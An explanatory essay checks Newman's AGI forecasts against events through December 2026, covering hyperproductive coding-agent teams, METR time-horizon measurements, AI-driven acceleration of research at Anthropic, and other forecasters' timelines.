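In November 2025, *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) described software teams whose output seemed to be accelerating from week to week. Hyperproductivity is Newman's word for a way of working in which people delegate their job to AI and spend their time improving the tools that do it. The teams also use those tools to make better tools, so the gains can compound. Newman compared this with the feedback loop he had written about in 2023, except that this one still includes a person.

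His most detailed example is Jesse Vincent, an entrepreneur who built a set of instructions called Superpowers for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It makes the agent work through each project in a fixed order:

1. Ask questions until the task is clear.
2. Sketch a design and present it in short pieces for comment.
3. Write a detailed plan.
4. Check the plan against the task and the design.
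5. Carry out a few steps at a time, checking the work against the design after each batch.

The agent writes tests before it writes any code, then revises the code until it passes them. Vincent also gave it 1,600 words of rules. One requires it to find the cause of a fault and never just patch the symptom. Another requires it to keep a journal of failed approaches, a simple substitute for the memory that Newman thought models lacked.

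One of the first skills Vincent taught the agent was how to create new skills. When he describes a new way of working, Claude writes the instructions and tests them as it would test a program. It makes up a task that needs the skill, confirms that an agent fails without it, and checks that one succeeds with it. A Microsoft team under Sam Schillace, who co-founded Google Docs with Newman, was building a similar system called Amplifier and using it to improve itself. Paul Payne, an engineer on the team, thought programmers like himself had months left rather than years.

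Newman asked himself whether he should give up his belief that full automation of software engineering was years away. "My confidence is shaken, but not yet broken," he wrote. He had several reasons to expect limits:

- As far as he knew, the teams were all working on small, new projects. Most software engineers maintain large old ones, and the biggest project the Amplifier team had reported was Amplifier.
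- On complex, unfamiliar problems, agents still chased unimportant details or persisted with an approach that couldn't work. An agent that reviews its own work will catch obvious errors but may miss failures of judgement.
- The teams naturally chose tasks that suited their tools, so other tasks might gain much less.
- These were exceptional people, and small exceptional teams have always achieved a lot. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars.
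- Practitioners found the work exhausting, because they had to supervise several agents at once and any routine they settled into was the next thing to automate. Some teams also spent thousands of dollars a day on AI.

His evidence was no stronger on the other side. He knew of at least three such teams and relied on what they said about themselves, and he had no measurement of how much more they produced. He therefore named four signs that would show that hyperproductivity was more than a niche:

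1. The number of hyperproductive teams rises dramatically.
2. Teams move to ready-made frameworks such as Amplifier and stop building their own from scratch.
3. The approach works in a broad range of situations, some with large-scale impact, and no longer only for tiny teams with new projects and well-defined tasks.
4. Potentially, people use it widely outside software engineering.

Newman didn't expect an immediate upheaval even then. Microsoft's engineers might work ten times faster, but that wouldn't make Office ten times better. He expected a flood of new startups first, then a major impact once the leading AI laboratories adopted the approach, because that might start an intelligence explosion. He had only a few reports, but they suggested that the laboratories hadn't adopted it yet.

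The second sign soon had some support. By April 2026, Superpowers was a popular open-source framework, according to MLOps Community's *The Creator of Superpowers* (2026). Lichtenberg's *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, had stopped writing code by hand about a month before Newman's essay appeared. But Newman meant more than leaving the code to an AI, because a hyperproductive team also has to keep improving its tools.

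### His view in 2026

Newman began building software with Claude in December 2025. By the time of the Cognitive Revolution interview in April 2026, he had about 15 personal projects. The largest collects his email and chat messages, asks a language model whether each one is urgent, and shows him only those that are. Engineers at software companies were telling him that one person with a set of agents now did the work of a whole team.

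Newman still doubted that AI could be trusted with large, mature systems, but he was no longer confident that this doubt would hold for long. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked how he would now handle a project from his time at SentinelOne, where he helped replace the data engine under the company's main product without interrupting the service. Newman said he would have Claude investigate a hundred questions about the old system, since a mistake there couldn't bring the product down. He wouldn't let it build the new engine with little human review, though he added, "In a year or two, I wonder."

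His most direct statement about timelines that year also comes from Cognitive Revolution. He said it was getting harder to stick to his convictions, but that AI with the full depth and range of human ability was still "quite a ways" off, which "might only be like five years now". Labenz had brought up Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model that neither of them had used and that was remarkably good at finding security flaws. Newman gave it 300 points on a scale where full human ability was about 50,000, though the numbers aren't measurements. He found it frustratingly hard to give good examples of what was missing, and worried a little that this meant he was wrong.

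In 2024 he had thought robust agents would probably arrive between 2034 and 2064. He now took seriously an earlier date, 2031 (five years from April 2026), for a milestone at least as demanding. But he gave 2031 as a possibility, without a probability, and it is still later than 2029, the earliest date he had named. He didn't return to his argument that AGI before the end of 2028 was hard to imagine.

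Newman expected rapid change before AGI because he thought AI's impact depended on much more than the models. Labenz read out a passage from Second Thoughts in which Newman described that impact as the product of eight factors, including training, app design, users' skill and the number of people using AI. If each factor improved by 30% in a year, the product would grow about eightfold. Newman thought this also explained why AI seemed to advance in jumps. For example, he and many others started coding with Claude in the same month, partly because they had read that it was now worth trying.

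Newman was less sure than before about AI self-improvement. He said it was plausible that AI research would be automated within a year, and also plausible that some part of it would take much longer. He still didn't know what that work involved, which he had asked others to explain a year earlier. An engineer who has spent years designing training tasks for reasoning models may have judgement that a beginner lacks, and he couldn't tell how much of that judgement AI would need.

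He had also become less sure of the central prediction in his 2024 forecast, that practice on problems with checkable answers wouldn't carry over to other kinds of work. In 2026 he left open whether AI that was superhuman at coding and mathematics would soon master marketing, teaching and managing a team. He was also unsure whether robots would need decades more work or would improve quickly once a superintelligent AI was working on them.

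Other forecasters hadn't solved this problem either. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it were still odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines and a real café where an AI manager dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

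## His forecasts checked against events up to December 2026

Newman's predictions can be judged right or wrong. He offered his two scenarios only as the edges of a range, so they can be judged by which one events resemble more. His nine indicators are signs of a fast path to AGI, and the check is whether each has appeared.

Much of what Newman wrote can't be scored because he rarely gave probabilities. If he had given many events an 80% chance, readers could later count how many of them happened. He wrote that robust agents were "probably" 10 to 40 years away, and their arrival next year wouldn't strictly contradict that. He also wrote that AGI before the end of 2028 was hard to imagine, but he listed conditions under which it could happen, so AGI in 2027 would be consistent with his statement.

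| Forecast or scenario element | Date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and exploration for week-long software projects probably won't be solved well by 2027 | 2023 | Mixed, leaning wrong |
| AI is highly unlikely to automate 99% of remote jobs within four years | 2023 | Not yet decidable |
| Language models will keep producing impressive results for a few more years | April 2024 | Borne out |
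| Those results won't go very far towards general-purpose agents | April 2024 | Mixed |
| Better models will reveal weaknesses nobody could see before | April 2024 | Borne out |
| Robust agents are at least five years away | April 2024 | Not yet decidable |
| AGI before the end of 2028 is hard to imagine | January 2025 | Not yet decidable |
| Slow scenario: reasoning models improve only on encapsulated tasks | January 2025 | Mixed |
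| Slow scenario: AI speeds up AI research only twofold | January 2025 | Mixed |
| Fast scenario: 2026 really is the Year of the Agent | January 2025 | Borne out for software, open elsewhere |
| Fast scenario: progress doesn't need ever-larger models | January 2025 | Borne out |
| Solving hard mathematics with insight is more than a short step away | August 2025 | Wrong |

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, about 16 months after Newman's essay. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, Krietzberg (2025) called the release "more of an upgrade than a great leap forward". That fits Newman's modest expectations. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several developers had by then completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without a very large jump in ability.

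One of the biggest changes in GPT-5 was that it decides for itself whether a question needs long thought. Before, users had to choose a reasoning model. According to many reports, GPT-5 often chose wrongly. Second Thoughts pointed out how odd it was that AI could solve PhD-level problems but couldn't reliably tell which questions needed long thought. This is the kind of weakness Newman had predicted in 2024, because nobody could have noticed it until a model had to make that choice.

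His low expectations for agents were accurate for GPT-5 but not for long afterwards. In February 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Newman started building software with Claude in December 2025.

### The length of tasks

When Newman discussed METR's time horizons in August 2025, the longest was about two hours. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to about 10 hours by December 2026, and doubling every four months would have raised it to 32 hours.

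The actual figure was higher. On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The two figures are consistent. Going from two hours to a 40-hour week takes 4.3 doublings, or about 15 and a half months at that rate. About the same time had passed since GPT-5's release.

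The measurements are much less certain than the trend line suggests. METR's earlier task set had few long tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that any result above 16 hours was unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR urged readers to take warnings about noise in this estimate seriously. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the two-hour figure from 2025.

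Still, the direction of the error is clear. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that guess much too conservative.

Newman's view that doublings wouldn't get easier has some support. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to see how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range each doubling of the time adds roughly the same difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. That would make some of the early doublings unusually easy, but there is no sign that the later ones get easier. If they don't, the recent speed-up comes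 from faster progress in AI.

A month of work is about two doublings longer than a week. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach month-long tasks in the summer of 2027. Newman's figures imply either autumn 2027 or spring 2029, so this would be a little before the earlier date.

The week-long software project he used as a test in 2023 is harder to judge. He doubted that AI would have the necessary memory and exploration abilities in usable form by 2027, and AI now completes some projects of that length. But a week-long time horizon means that AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people a week, and those tasks are self-contained and can be graded by a computer. METR likens its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project, and has found that AI does worse on messier tasks and when people grade the work as a whole.

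Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. These are close to what Newman meant by "encapsulated" tasks, although in his slow scenario even encapsulated tasks become especially difficult beyond a few hours.

### The nine indicators

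If AGI was close, nearly all of Newman's signs should have shown major progress by the end of 2026.

| Sign | Has it appeared? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning models keep improving, including on tasks without clear answers | Partly | Huge gains in mathematics and coding, weak results on judgement |
| 2. AI breaks out of the chat window | Partly | Coding agents work in real projects, but other office work is less clear |
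| 3. Fewer silly mistakes, harder to fool | Unclear | Newman set no measure |
| 4. Widespread use of agents | Partly | Common in software |
| 5. People give AI longer tasks | Yes, in software | Coding agents handle large tasks and people pay for them |
| 6. Use beyond early adopters | Unclear | No visible effect on national productivity |
| 7. A larger model that improves on many fronts | Unclear | Better models came, but not clearly through size |
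| 8. Data-centre spending grows geometrically | Probably | Computing capacity was growing geometrically in 2026 |
| 9. A breakthrough every year | Unclear | No obvious equal of reasoning models, but much research is secret |

On the first sign, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* suggested looking for unambiguously superhuman scores on tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines. The best score in the paper that introduced the test in January 2025 was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Newman had wanted a major step in 2025, but progress was very rapid even with the delay.

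He also wanted the training methods to extend to tasks without clear right answers, but the evidence for that is much weaker. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two kinds of task are too few to settle the question, but designing tests is part of AI research, so the result on test design is direct evidence about how much of that research AI can take over.

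This closely resembles the "awkward intermediate period" of the fast scenario. It also matches part of the slow scenario, in which reasoning models improve only on encapsulated tasks. The two scenarios differ in how much AI achieves despite that weakness, and events so far have been closer to the fast one, at least in software. Kokotajlo (2026) noted in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Claude Code's annualised revenue was over $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release.

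Resistance to manipulation is difficult to score. Newman's standard was that agents resist trickery and scams well enough that these don't hold back adoption. Coding agents pass this test, since programmers have adopted them quickly, but programmers may just accept the risk. Their choice doesn't show that an agent could safely handle a stranger's email or bank account.

Newman had hoped to see the seventh sign by the end of 2025. In August 2025, he wasn't sure that anyone had deployed a model larger than GPT-4, although GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 might have been somewhat larger. This is consistent with Greenblatt's remark about bigger training runs, because a developer can use more computing power to train a model without making it larger.

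Newman's eighth sign requires an actual increase in spending. Computing capacity is only indirect evidence of that, but he wrote in his spring 2026 essay that it was doubling every seven months, which would be hard without rapidly growing budgets.

The ninth sign, breakthroughs, matters most to his argument. He asked for a fundamentally new technique each year, preferably one that allowed continuous learning, access to knowledge in the world or robust work over several hours. AI can now work on tasks that take several hours, but it is hard to name a single invention since o1 that made this possible. Many smaller improvements may have been enough, in which case Newman overestimated the need for breakthroughs. Laboratories may also have made breakthroughs and kept them secret. Newman expected the public to be able to observe breakthroughs, and that no longer looks like a safe assumption. Of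 the abilities he listed, continuous learning is still the most clearly missing.

### Has AI more than doubled the speed of AI research?

In the slow scenario, AI speeds up the laboratories' research only about twofold by 2035. Anthropic may have reached that speedup in 2026. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

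METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress was 1.9 times as fast on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, in which case AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

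The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis methods (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

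By contrast, Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. A month later, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The October report is better evidence because it rests on a measurement.

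Newman's factor of two, however, applied to the work of the people searching for breakthroughs. Doubling overall progress requires a larger gain than that, as Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only algorithms speed up, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If they used to supply half of the growth, they must improve three times as fast.
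2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. An algorithmic speed-up of two to three times then requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement further, perhaps to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar gain of about 12 times. Cotra called the estimate very uncertain, and its first step depends on how much algorithms contributed to earlier growth. If they supplied 90% of it, they need to improve only 2.1 times as fast, and the second step gives 4.5 times the labour. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times, the two steps give a labour gain of about two to three times. Newman's limit therefore looks too low for Anthropic's researchers, though it may hold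 for the company's overall progress.

Greenblatt had given a tenfold gain a 20% chance of happening by January 2027. Newman had said that a gain of this size would probably shorten his timelines if it came from AI that was still far from AGI. Nobody has directly measured such a gain, but AI still seems far from AGI, since models can't yet design a test that METR's researchers would use.

Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. By Amdahl's law, even if Claude did that 26% instantly, the whole would go only 1.35 times faster. If METR's estimate is right, AI must also be helping people a lot with the work they still lead. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This counts against Newman's expectation that activities AI couldn't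 speed up would soon hold back the rest.

### Insight in mathematics and progress without larger models

Newman suspected in August 2025 that AI was more than a short step from solving hard mathematical problems with real insight. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The proof does not fit well with Newman's description of models that rely on obscure theorems or brute force.

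The proof settles his doubt about mathematics, but not his larger doubt about whether mathematical insight would give a model an advantage in messier fields. METR's results on judgement show little sign of such an advantage so far.

The fast scenario's claim that progress wouldn't depend on ever-larger models has held up well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which also fits the fast scenario, where laboratories need chips mainly for experiments and synthetic data.

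### The economy and other forecasters' dates

So far, the wider economy looks more like the slow scenario. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. But large changes in a small field can have little effect on national figures. If AI doubled the speed of work that takes up 2% of all working hours, productivity would rise by only about 1%.

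Newman had allowed for slow adoption on the way to AGI. But he added that if inertia was a major barrier, that might be a sign that AI still wasn't very flexible, because a system that adapts to a job as a new employee would should require less reorganisation.

Other forecasters have mostly moved towards earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Both forecasters' medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. A later update shortened the group's timelines slightly more.

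In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, Digg reported. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, so it doesn't have to do physical work or replace 95% of the economy. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic implied superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. The estimate in the Redwood Research post was more cautious, with a slightly below 30% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, up from about 15%.

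Most of these milestones are easier to reach than Newman's AGI, so an Automated Coder in 2028 would be compatible with AGI in 2031, the date he suggested in April 2026. Legg's forecast is harder to reconcile with Newman's 2024 view that robust agents were at least five years away. Legg thinks an AI that could do most people's cognitive work will more likely than not arrive before 2028, and such an AI would probably have to be a robust agent.
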